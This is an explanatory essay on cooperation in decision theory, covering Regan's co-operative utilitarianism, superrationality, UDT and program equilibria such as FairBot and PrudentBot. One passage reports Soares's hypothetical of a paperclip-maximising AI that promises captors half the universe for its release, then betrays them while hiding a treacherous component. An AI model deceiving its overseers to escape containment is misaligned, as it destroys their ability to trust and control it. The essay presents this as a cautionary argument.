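|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences, given what everyone else does. Both agents act rightly if both push, but they also act rightly if neither does, because either one pushing alone would lower the outcome from 6 points to 0. So both agents can do what act utilitarianism requires and still end up with 4 points less than if both had pushed.

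If two agents' combined acts produce the best possible total, each act must be the best available given the other, since otherwise one agent could improve the total by changing its act alone. Individually right choices are therefore necessary for the best result, but they don't guarantee it.

Regan's act utilitarianism judges an agent's choice by what the other agent actually does, whereas a CDT agent has to choose by its beliefs about what the other will do. Suppose Whiff follows CDT and thinks Poof will push with probability *p*. Pushing has an expected value of 10*p* and not pushing has an expected value of 6(1 − *p*), so Whiff pushes only if *p* is above 3/8. If two CDT agents each put the chance at 30%, neither pushes, and seeing this makes each more pessimistic that the other will push in future. Two FDT agents who know they run the same procedure consider only the outcomes in which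 their choices match, so both push.

Many people find it obvious that both should push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie similarly argued that rational, well-meaning and well-informed agents would reach the best outcome without any special principle. Regan agrees that it is obvious what they should do, but he denies that act utilitarianism explains why, because if Poof doesn't push, the right act for Whiff under that theory is not to push either.

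One could also argue from symmetry that Whiff and Poof should do the same thing because they are in the same position, and that the best thing for both to do is push. Regan answers with a game in which the total is 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one pushes and 0 if neither does. The symmetry argument implies that both should push, which gives a total of 3. They can get 4 only by acting differently, even though their positions are identical.

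Peter Singer and others suggested another fix: give each participant a share of the credit for what the group achieves. Regan considers 100 agents who can produce a benefit of 50 if at least 60 of them take part. An agent who stays out produces a benefit of 1 on its own. If 59 agents are already taking part, a 60th agent's share would be 50/60, or about 0.83. This is less than 1, so the agent stays out, and the group loses 50 units to gain 1.

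### What Regan's proof rules out

Suppose instead that each agent does its part in whatever pattern would be best if everyone joined in. If both Whiff and Poof follow this rule, they get 10. But if Poof has decided not to push, Whiff still pushes and the total is 0, when Whiff could have got 6 by not pushing. So the rule produces the best outcome when everyone follows it, but it can misguide an agent who follows it alone. Act utilitarianism guides a lone follower correctly but doesn't guarantee the best outcome when everyone follows it.

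Regan wanted a theory that passes both tests and also works when only some agents follow it. He calls a theory adaptable if the agents who follow it, however many there are, always produce the best consequences they can as a group, given what everyone else does.

He then proves that no theory concerned only with acts can be adaptable. By this he means a theory that, for any given behaviour by the other agents, picks out one or more of the available acts and counts anyone who does one of them as following it. The proof is short:

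1. Suppose that such a theory, T, is adaptable, and that Poof doesn't push.
2. If a group does as well as it can, each member's act is the best available given the others' acts. So if Whiff follows T, he must not push.
3. T has to permit at least one act, so it permits exactly that one. Whiff follows T just by not pushing.
4. By the same reasoning, Poof follows T by not pushing if Whiff doesn't push.
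5. Now suppose that neither pushes. Both follow T, and they get 6 when they could have got 10. So T isn't adaptable.

Even an infallible procedure for working out what act utilitarianism requires wouldn't help Whiff and Poof, because both could use it and correctly conclude that they shouldn't push. Regan argues that the same reasoning applies to voting, paying taxes and saving scarce resources.

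The proof applies only to theories that require nothing beyond a choice of whether to push, as a silly theory shows. Under this theory, each agent must push if the other pushes, and otherwise must refrain while thinking of a larger number than the other is thinking of. Whiff and Poof can't both think of the larger number, so they can both follow the theory only if they both push. That makes the theory adaptable in this example, even though the numbers they think of have no effect on the outcome.

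Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, requires something more sensible in addition to the act. Each agent should:

1. be ready to take part in a joint effort to produce the best consequences;
2. work out which other agents are willing and able to do the same;
3. find out how everyone else is behaving, or would respond;
4. identify the best plan for the co-operators, given the behaviour of the rest;
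5. carry out its own part of that plan.

If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff recognises this and doesn't push either, which secures 6. If both follow the theory, each identifies the other as a co-operator and both push. They can't end up with 6, because an agent who treated the other as unwilling would have made a mistake at the second step, and Regan counts agents as following the theory only if they carry out the steps correctly.

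That makes the second step very demanding. An agent qualifies as a co-operator only if it wants the best outcome, understands the situation and has correctly identified the other co-operators, who must have correctly identified it. The economist Roy Harrod had suggested something similar decades earlier, and the philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed the suggestion as either circular or contradictory. Regan replies that the agents can keep checking each other's conclusions and that they succeed if they all stop at the same point, though he concedes that his theory leaves some leeway about when they stop. For everyday use he recommends a rougher version, in which an agent estimates how many others are willing to co-operate and then does its part.

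Some of Regan's difficulties are similar to ones that decision theorists met later. In one of his cases, a mad telepath will bomb a department store if he catches Whiff using the co-operative procedure. Using the procedure would then be disastrous, but Regan's definition of adaptability counts only the consequences of the acts that agents choose, not those of the procedure they use. The telepath resembles the Omega who empties an envelope for followers of theory A, and Regan excludes him for much the same reason that Yudkowsky and Soares exclude unfair problems. In another case, Poof is willing to co-operate if and only if Whiff believes he isn't, so Whiff can't have a correct belief about Poof's willingness, much as no oracle could give a definite answer about Liar. Regan considered this troublesome but not devastating, and left it partly unresolved.

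In a LessWrong discussion of the proof, under the post *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, one commenter objected to judging a theory by agents who merely happen to do what it recommends. The commenter said that if we want to choose a theory to follow, we should look at agents who work out what it recommends and then do it, because other agents will form expectations about them. The post's author replied that he had learned the same lesson from Regan's book.

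The commenter's proposal doesn't by itself refute Regan's proof, since Whiff and Poof can both compute the act-utilitarian answer and still get 6. But it explains why FDT does better in this example. An FDT agent takes into account that another agent runs the same procedure, so it considers how the other decides as well as which button it presses. This helps only when the agents know that their procedures match, whereas Regan's theory is meant for agents who may share only a goal and a willingness to cooperate.

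### When following a theory defeats its own aims

Whiff and Poof want the same thing. When agents want different things, we can still ask whether everyone following a theory helps each agent get what the theory tells it to pursue. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this question famous. In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979), he asked whether people could achieve their moral aims less well by doing what their morality tells them to do, and he treated the question more fully in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

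As Adams (1989) explains Parfit's terms, a theory is self-defeating if following it, or trying to, isn't the most effective way to achieve the aims it gives people. The failure is direct if it comes from doing what the theory recommends, and indirect if it comes from trying to or being disposed to. It is individual if one person's adherence frustrates that person's aims, and collective if everyone's adherence frustrates everyone's aims.

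In the prisoner's dilemma, the theory that each person should pursue their own interests is directly and collectively self-defeating. Both players do what is best for themselves given the other's choice, but each gets 1 point when both could have had 3 by cooperating. But the theory isn't directly and individually self-defeating, because each player gets more by defecting than they would have got by cooperating alone.

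Changing the players' motives doesn't necessarily help. If the points are benefits to the players' children, and each parent cares only about their own child, both parents defect and both children get 1 point instead of 3. Parfit argued that common-sense morality is directly collectively self-defeating in such cases, because it gives people different aims, and that it should be revised.

Act utilitarianism does better by Parfit's test than by Regan's. A theory is directly collectively self-defeating only if everyone successfully following it is certain to produce a worse result. Whiff and Poof can both follow act utilitarianism successfully by pushing, so they aren't certain to do badly, though they have no guarantee of doing well. Regan makes this point when he compares his proof with earlier charges that utilitarianism defeats itself.

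Parfit didn't think that collective self-defeat refutes the self-interest theory, because the theory is about what each individual has reason to do, and each individual who follows it does better than they would by departing from it alone. He thought collective self-defeat does count against a moral code, because a moral code is addressed to everyone together. The paper *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating* rejects this, and uses examples to argue that morality and every other interesting kind of norm are sometimes collectively self-defeating.

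So whether mutual defection counts against CDT depends on what we want a decision theory for. CDT's defenders can give the reply Parfit gives on behalf of self-interest if CDT is a theory of what one agent has reason to do, but not if it is a code for a population of agents.

### The agent doesn't choose for the others

The main objection to general adoption as a standard for individual choice can be set out in steps:

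1. A decision theory is supposed to guide an agent's own choice.
2. The choice should depend on what the agent can expect if it takes each option open to it.
3. "Everyone follows this theory" isn't one of those options. The agent chooses its own act, and the other agents choose theirs.
4. The payoffs under general adoption are therefore not, in general, the payoffs of anything the agent can do.
5. So good results under general adoption don't give the agent a reason to follow the theory.

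A designer whose program meets only copies of itself can reject the third step, but can't do this for programs that other people write.

Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, finds a different weakness. An agent's options depend on what other people will do, and many of those people are also trying to work out what they ought to do. Their behaviour depends partly on the correct answer, if they can find it, so guidance for rational agents can't just react to the world as it is. This is a good reason for a theorist not to treat everyone's behaviour as fixed while deciding what everyone should do. It is a weaker reason for an agent in the middle of an interaction, because the others may have reached a wrong answer, or the right answer may be to defect.

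Regan's theory partly avoids the objection, since a co-operative utilitarian checks who is co-operating before joining in. This works because everyone involved has the same goal. In the strangers' prisoner's dilemma, checking isn't enough, because Row does better by cooperating only if its choice is somehow linked to Column's.

### Assuming that others reason alike

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed such a link in 1983 and called it superrationality. In a symmetric game, where all players face the same options and payoffs, a superrational player assumes that the other superrational players will make the same choice it does. It then picks the option that is best for each player if all of them choose it.

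Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* adapts an example from Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter asking them to reply with C or D, and they can't communicate with each other. Each C adds $2 to the payoff of every other participant, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. Everyone gets $38 if all twenty send C, but only $5 if all send D. A lone defector gets $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Whatever the others do, a participant gets $5 more by sending D, so a CDT agent sends D. A superrational agent compares $38 with $5 and sends C.

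The players needn't be exact copies of each other, as they are in the twin prisoner's dilemma, for an EDT agent to send C. Suppose the agent thinks each of the other 19 players is Δ more likely to send C if the agent does. Sending C then raises the amount it expects from the others by 19 × $2 × Δ and costs it $5, so it is worth doing if Δ is above 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With more participants, a smaller Δ would be enough.

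Whether the link exists depends on what the letter tells the participants. In one version of the game, it tells them that they are all highly rational, and in another, that they think alike about strange problems. The first version supports cooperation less than it seems to, because a defender of CDT can agree that all rational players will make the same choice and say that the choice is D. On this view, a player who chooses C only shows that it isn't rational. The second version relies on how these people actually reason, so it doesn't depend on settling which choice is rational.

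Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few implications for dealings between agents on Earth, because we usually have other evidence about what people will do, and our own choice adds little. He applies it to civilisations too distant to interact with us, about which we have almost no other evidence. In one example, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. It can gain 1 unit by its own values, or produce 100 units for distant agents who also care about other things. If enough of those agents face the reverse choice and reason in a similar way, the agent's helping them is evidence that they will help it too. The argument requires a great deal of correlation with beings nobody has observed, and an agent that follows CDT won't accept it.

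Superrational players can also do badly because they choose alike. In Regan's game with totals of 3, 4 and 0, they can't arrange for exactly one of them to push. They do best if each pushes with probability 80%, which gives an average total of 3.2. Hofstadter described a harsher case in which a trillionaire offers $1 billion to one of twenty people, provided that exactly one of them sends a telegram. Each superrational player should send one with probability 1 in 20. Exactly one telegram then arrives about 38% of the time, and otherwise nobody gets anything. If they could agree on a sender in advance, one of them would be certain to get the money.

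The idea also gives no definite answer in games where players have different positions, and theorists have not agreed on how to extend it to them. A superrational player in the prisoner's dilemma defects against an opponent who isn't superrational, so it has to know which kind of opponent it faces. This is also the second step of Regan's procedure.

### Games in which everyone wants the same thing

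In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* (2018), Vladimir Slepnev tried to do without assuming similarity. He considered games in which all players have the same utility function, and argued that everyone using UDT is then a Nash equilibrium that gives every player the highest possible expected utility. As with Whiff and Poof, if the players' joint policy already has the highest expected utility, no player can raise it by switching alone. Because they share a utility function, no player has a reason to switch.

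A puzzle by the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh shows why Slepnev means UDT and not just any way of maximising. Ten people want a charity to get as much money as possible. A fair coin determines whether one or nine of them become "deciders", who don't learn how many deciders there are. Each decider says yes or no. If they all say no, the charity gets $700. If they all say yes, it gets $1,000 when there are nine deciders and $100 when there is one. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

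Before the coin toss, a policy of saying yes is worth $550 on average, and a policy of saying no is worth $700. But a person is nine times as likely to be chosen as a decider if there are nine deciders than if there is one. For someone who is chosen, the probability of nine deciders therefore rises to 90%, and "everyone says yes" now seems to be worth $910. A UDT agent follows the policy that was best under its prior and says no, so a group of ten such agents gets the charity $700 on average.

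Slepnev stated the idea as a rule for games in which the players share a goal. Each player should follow the simplest equilibrium that maximises everyone's expected utility, and keep to it however their beliefs change during the game. He thought people could use this rule in real life, unlike versions of UDT that require an agent to prove detailed theorems about other minds. The other players only have to be rational enough, and they have no incentive to cheat.

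A commenter pointed out that this still requires an assumption about the others. If the other nine people have all decided to say yes, a tenth who says no is likely to ruin the donation, and lowers the charity's expected gain under the prior from $550 to $130. "Everyone says yes" is therefore also an equilibrium, and a bad one, like Whiff and Poof leaving their buttons alone. Slepnev accepted only that a player is justified in assuming that the others use UDT. He said he was very unsure about the idea and kept changing his mind.

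The discussion also produced a game in which it matters that agents choose whole policies. An experimenter puts Alice and Bob in separate rooms and tells each to press button 1 or button 2. Their instructions may differ. If both obey, both win $500. If only one obeys, both win $100, and if neither does, they get nothing. In an early version of UDT, an agent told to press 1 looks for a proof of what happens if everyone who receives that instruction obeys it. It can't easily find one, because the payoff also depends on what the other player does after a different instruction. In the later version, the agent compares complete rules for responding to instructions and can prove that always obeying wins $500.

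If several joint policies are equally good, the players need the same way of breaking ties. Slepnev regarded this as a technical detail that every decision theory needs, but in a game between strangers it can be the only difficulty. If Whiff and Poof scored 10 for matching and 0 for not matching, they couldn't use UDT alone to choose a button position.

Slepnev also proposed extending the rule to players with different utility functions if some of them can jointly secure the best possible result for every one of them. This covers the stag hunt, in which two hunters get the most by catching a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone. It doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, because each player's best result is to defect while the other cooperates. Slepnev was a little worried that his rule left out even the perfectly symmetric prisoner's dilemma, but he also saw this as a sign that he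 had drawn the boundary in the right place, because players who share a goal have no reason to cheat, while players in a prisoner's dilemma need some protection against cheating. He said he had been excited about reflective oracles until he realised that an oracle would need a will of its own to pull players away from mutual defection.

### Being seen to cooperate

In the 1980s, the philosopher David Gauthier argued that self-interest can supply the missing protection if people can see what kind of agent they are dealing with. He contrasted straightforward maximisers, who always do what is best for themselves given what others do, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return and defect against everyone else. A constrained maximiser's disposition affects how others treat it, even though it doesn't choose what they follow. Other constrained maximisers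 will cooperate with it, but they will avoid or defect against a straightforward maximiser.

Gauthier didn't assume that people can read each other perfectly. He thought it was enough for them to do better than guesswork. We can see how much better with the strangers' payoffs. Suppose that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate 80% of the time, that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one 20% of the time, and that otherwise both players defect:

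| Share of constrained maximisers | Constrained maximiser's average | Straightforward maximiser's average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.70 | 1.40 |
| 20% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 1.08 |

Constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones only when they make up more than a fifth of the population. If recognition is less reliable, that share has to be higher. Even if nearly everyone is constrained, the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other has to be more than twice the chance that a straightforward one deceives a constrained one. So Gauthier's argument is about mixed populations, and it doesn't show that a lone constrained maximiser gains anything among straightforward ones.

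It also leaves an opening for defenders of CDT. They can agree that becoming a constrained maximiser is beneficial, as is becoming a one-boxer before the prediction, but deny that cooperating is rational once the other player's choice is settled. In Parfit's terms, self-interest is then indirectly and individually self-defeating, because people who are disposed always to act on it do worse by that same standard. Parfit accepted that the theory can imply that someone should become trustworthy for this reason, but he didn't think this refuted it.

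An agent whose cooperation others can see has a reason to look cooperative, and a stronger reason to look cooperative while defecting. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, has made this point against people who expect AI systems following such theories to be friendly. He thinks they misunderstand why these agents cooperate. An agent that follows FDT or a similar theory cooperates with others like it because it gets more of what it wants that way, not out of any general liking for cooperation.

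In Soares's simplest example, a variant of Newcomb's problem, an entity puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other, whatever it expects the agent to do. An FDT agent takes both boxes because the amounts don't depend on its choice. For the same reason, it defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

There is an exception if other agents care how an agent treats rocks. Suppose 10% of its opponents are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that cooperate with them and would also cooperate with a rock. With the strangers' payoffs, an agent that cooperates with everyone gets 3 on average. One that exploits rocks gets 5 from a tenth of its opponents and 1 from the rest, for an average of 1.4. Cooperating with rocks is therefore better as long as they make up less than half of the opponents. But the agent benefits from cooperating with rocks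 only because of the other agents' policy, and Soares doubts that many agents would have one like it.

He applies this to an AI that wants only paperclips and promises its captors half the universe if they release it. Suppose they examine it, can't fully understand it, and put the chance that it will keep its promise at 50%. They may think an expected quarter of the universe is a good deal, so they let it out. But they would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, and a treacherous AI gets twice as many paperclips. Their choice doesn't depend on what the AI will do later, so the AI has no reason to keep its promise.

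The bargain would be worthwhile for the people only if they could tell an AI that will keep its word from one that only appears to. The AI could be honest with partners who could understand all of its code, while hiding from everyone else a part that lets it betray them. Soares thinks people who could detect this would already understand minds well enough to build an AI that gave them what they wanted without a bargain.

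## What agents can achieve when they read each other's programs

People who can't understand an AI's code can't tell whether it will keep a promise. Two programs may be better able to judge each other's promises, because each can receive the other's complete source code before they interact. Game theorists study this situation through program games, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the others' source code and outputs an action in an ordinary game such as the prisoner's dilemma.

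A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the players choose programs. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea under this name in 2004. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits two economists with finding its best-known example in the 1980s.

CliqueBot, as Barasz and colleagues call it, is a program that cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With the payoffs of the strangers' prisoner's dilemma, two players who submit CliqueBot get 3 each. If one of them switches to any other program, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once.

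But the two texts have to match exactly. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two such programs will defect if one has an extra comment in its code, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A designer could add a list of approved opponents, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it. Running the opponent's program fails too, because it leads to the endless loop that reflective oracles were designed to avoid.

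### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable.

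It is harder to see what two FairBots do when they meet. Each needs a proof that the other cooperates, so it looks as if both will search in vain and then defect. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and that not one got it right at first. The two FairBots cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

If arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then arithmetic proves S.

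Even a sound proof system can't prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for every S. In Critch's example, if arithmetic proved "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it would also prove the Riemann hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

Consider two FairBots whose code may differ. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

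1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds a proof and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable.
3. By step 1, A and B are then both true.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. This follows from how the FairBots work, so arithmetic can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

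Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. It relies mainly on Löb's theorem, which has a short proof. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose L is provable. Arithmetic can check proofs, so it can prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof of S. By the theorem's assumption, S is then true. This shows that if L is provable, then S, which is equivalent to L. So L is provable, and therefore S is too.

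Two FairBots can cooperate without matching source code, and in some cases even with proof systems that contradict each other. The outcome depends on which action requires the proof. Two programs that defect if they can prove that their opponent defects, and otherwise cooperate, will defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. The proof is the same five-step argument with "cooperates" and "defects" exchanged. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report several unexpected outcomes, some cooperative and some uncooperative, and argue that game theory is still poorly equipped for games of this kind.

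### FairBot as Grim Trigger

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Abram Demski describes a way to make these results less mysterious. We can work out what two proof-based programs do by imagining that they play a series of rounds, where "provable" means "true in every earlier round". Everything counts as provable in the first round because there are no earlier rounds. The programs' real actions are the ones they eventually repeat in every round.

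FairBot then cooperates in the first round and keeps cooperating as long as its opponent always has, which is the repeated-game strategy Grim, or Grim Trigger. Two FairBots cooperate in every round. Against a program that always defects, FairBot cooperates once and defects from then on, so its real action is to defect. The program that needs a proof to defect does so in the first round, and two such programs defect against each other in every round.

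Demski offers this as an analogy to support his view that agents need something like learning to reason about each other. The analogy also helps explain a more selective program.

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 points when it could have had 5 by defecting. An example from Barasz and colleagues may persuade readers that decency doesn't require this. A person with a cold could go out and spread it, or stay at home. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate with it by infecting their friends.

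Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

The second condition excludes CooperateBot. To prove that an opponent meets this condition, PrudentBot may also assume that arithmetic is consistent. It needs this assumption because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and arithmetic alone can't prove that no such false proof exists. In Demski's picture, FairBot cooperates with everyone in the first round, even DefectBot, and the extra assumption lets PrudentBot disregard that round.

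With the strangers' payoffs, the program in each row gets the following against the program in each column:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column except CliqueBot's, where only another CliqueBot gets 3. Barasz and colleagues also prove that a program like PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats some third program. If it looked only for proofs about how the opponent treats it, it would get the same result for FairBot and CooperateBot and have to treat them alike.

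### Programs that run on real computers

These results assume programs that can search through proofs of any length, which no computer can do. Critch showed that programs can still cooperate when the length of the proofs is limited. His FairBot considers only proofs shorter than *k* characters, and two of these FairBots cooperate if *k* is large enough. The result extends to pairs of different programs if each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate, and each allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code. The theorem doesn't establish how large *k* must be in practice, and Barasz and colleagues warn that the computations might be intractably long.

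Critch considers this result a challenge to CDT. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither output can affect the other, so by CDT's reasoning either FairBot would gain 2 points by printing "defect" instead. But no program can defect while a FairBot cooperates with it, so a program that printed "defect" would not gain those 2 points.

A defender of CDT can accept all of this as advice to designers, just as a designer who follows CDT would build a one-boxer for Newcomb's problem. Even under CDT, a designer who knows the opponent is FairBot should submit a program that FairBot can prove will cooperate.

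Another practical drawback of proofs is that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, used simulation instead. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without simulating anything, which keeps the simulation from going on forever. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that action.

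When two of these programs meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on, until a program cooperates without running a simulation. Each program above it in the chain copies that cooperation, so both original programs cooperate. If ε is 5%, a chain contains 20 programs on average, including the one at the top.

Suppose a player submits a program that defects with probability *q* instead. Oesterheld's program sees a defection and copies it with probability (1 − ε)*q*. With the strangers' payoffs, the other player then averages

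3 − (1 − 3ε)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*².

If ε is at most one third, this average payoff is highest when *q* is 0, so a program gains nothing by defecting. At ε = 5%, a program that always defects averages only 1.2. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat and generalises the method to turn strategies for other repeated games into programs for a single round. Like FairBot, though, his program cooperates with CooperateBot.

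In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld examines whether programs built on different principles are compatible. One case pairs FairBot with his simulating program, which either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's action. If there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot finds it and cooperates, and so does the simulating program. By Löb's theorem, this implication means that such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate. Two designers could therefore reach mutual cooperation without having agreed on a method.

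### The folk theorem

Program games have many other equilibria. Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a set of payoffs can result from a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- the players could produce those payoffs in the original game, each choosing or randomising independently;
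- each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest level to which the others can hold it if it responds as well as possible.

In a two-player game, the minimax payoff is also the most a player can guarantee itself on average.

The proof generalises CliqueBot. Each program checks whether the others are exactly the expected ones and, if they are, plays its part in the chosen outcome. If one player has submitted a different program, the others hold that player to its minimax payoff, so nobody gains by switching.

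In the strangers' prisoner's dilemma, a player can always get 1 by defecting, and the other can hold it to 1. All of these are therefore equilibrium outcomes:

| Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 3 | 3 |
| Always | 40% of the time | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Never | Never | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, the row player always cooperates with an opponent that mostly defects. The row player's program is still a best response, because any other program would get at most 1.

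Letting players read each other's source code can make them worse off. Suppose each of two players can help or harm. A player who helps gets 1 point and gives the other 2, and a player who harms gets and gives nothing. Helping is better whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game both help and get 3 each. But a player can guarantee itself only 1 point, so when programs can read each other, there is also a program equilibrium in which each player averages 1.5. Each program helps half the time if the other is the expected program, and otherwise harms. This punishes a player who switches to a program that always helps, because the other program then harms and the player gets 1 instead of 1.5.

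Demski sees the folk theorem for repeated games as a similar warning. If the best available model of cooperation between UDT agents is effectively Grim Trigger, then getting them to cooperate means avoiding bad equilibria. He reports that this has proved difficult for the decision algorithms people know how to write.

### Why no program is best

No program does best against every opponent, so a designer can't ignore the equilibria and simply submit that program. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Against this opponent, X gets at most 1 point, while a program that always defects gets 5. If X is itself the program that always defects, almost any other program can do better.

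This opponent resembles the Omega who leaves an envelope empty for followers of theory A, so one could call it unfair for the same reason. Barasz and colleagues therefore ask whether a best program might exist within a narrower class. They define modal agents, which respond only to what they can prove about how their opponent acts towards them and towards certain simpler programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot isn't, because it treats two programs differently even if they always act alike.

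There is no clear winner among modal agents either. If two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, then a third cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, which both defect against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues think nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they have no formal criterion that excludes it.

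One of their examples is harder to dismiss as spite. WaitFairBot's move depends only on how its opponent plays against it, but it is slow to cooperate. In Demski's picture of rounds, it defects for a fixed number of rounds, then cooperates if the opponent has begun cooperating anyway. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot has to stop waiting for cooperation at some point, so it will fail to cooperate with a WaitFairBot whose delay is long enough. CooperateBot gets 3 points from such a WaitFairBot, and PrudentBot gets 1.

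Barasz and colleagues leave open whether a useful standard of optimality exists for modal agents. A program can still be the best choice given a designer's beliefs about its opponents, as in the format game.

### Simulation with more than two players

Oesterheld's program may run forever when there are three players. If it simulates both opponents, each simulation can start two more. With ε at 5%, each program starts 1.9 simulations on average, and the process has about a 5% chance of finishing.

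Cooper and colleagues avoid this by having each program first draw a random number of earlier "time steps". It then simulates all the programs at those earlier steps by controlling the random numbers those programs receive. A program at the first step acts without simulating anyone, so the process always ends. In effect, the programs simulate a repeated game in which each can respond to the whole history instead of just the last move.

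What agents can achieve this way depends on whether their programs can read a shared sequence of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove that if they can, a full folk theorem holds for any number of players, covering all feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than its minimax. If each program has only private randomness, some of those payoffs can't be achieved.

They illustrate the difference with three pirates dividing 30 pieces of gold. Each pirate can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If some defect, the first two defectors in a fixed order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. One lawyer can't stop this, but two can enforce an equal split that leaves each pirate with 9.

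With shared randomness, the other two pirates see the same simulated history, so when the first pirate defects, they both hire lawyers and she gets 9. With private randomness, she can defect three quarters of the time in a way that each of the others has at most a three-quarters chance of detecting. They detect it independently, so both hire lawyers at most 9 times in 16. She then averages at least 10.75, more than the 10 she gets by cooperating. If the others punish her by defecting instead, she still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that full cooperation isn't an equilibrium here for any programs that use each other's code only by running it, under a mild condition that prevents programs from running forever as a punishment.

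When each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from everyone's actions, programs that simulate each other can again reach any achievable payoffs above the minimax, using only private randomness. Simulating an opponent more than once can also help. Suppose one player can keep $3 or send it to a second player, who receives $6 and either keeps it all or returns $4. The first player submits a program that simulates the second player's program and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. If it simulates only once, the second player can keep everything a quarter of the time and average $2.25, which is more than the $2 from always returning $4. If it simulates twice and sends the money only when both simulations return $4, the second player does best by always returning $4.

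### Language models that write and read programs

Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could describe interactions between language models, with the prompts as the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, used ordinary code instead of prompts and first tested whether models could read it.

They took 239 strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked twelve models whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran each strategy to find the right answer. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6% correct on the original code. It scored 88.0% after they removed the comments and the revealing class names, and 84.2% after they replaced all names with meaningless strings. Asking the models to reason step by step helped a good deal. Mistral Small, for example,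 improved from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. Strategies that randomise were harder to classify.

So the models weren't relying mainly on names such as "Tit for Tat", but the question concerned a very simple opponent. To predict what FairBot does against FairBot, a model would have to reason about two programs that each reason about the other, and Critch's mathematicians went wrong in that kind of reasoning.

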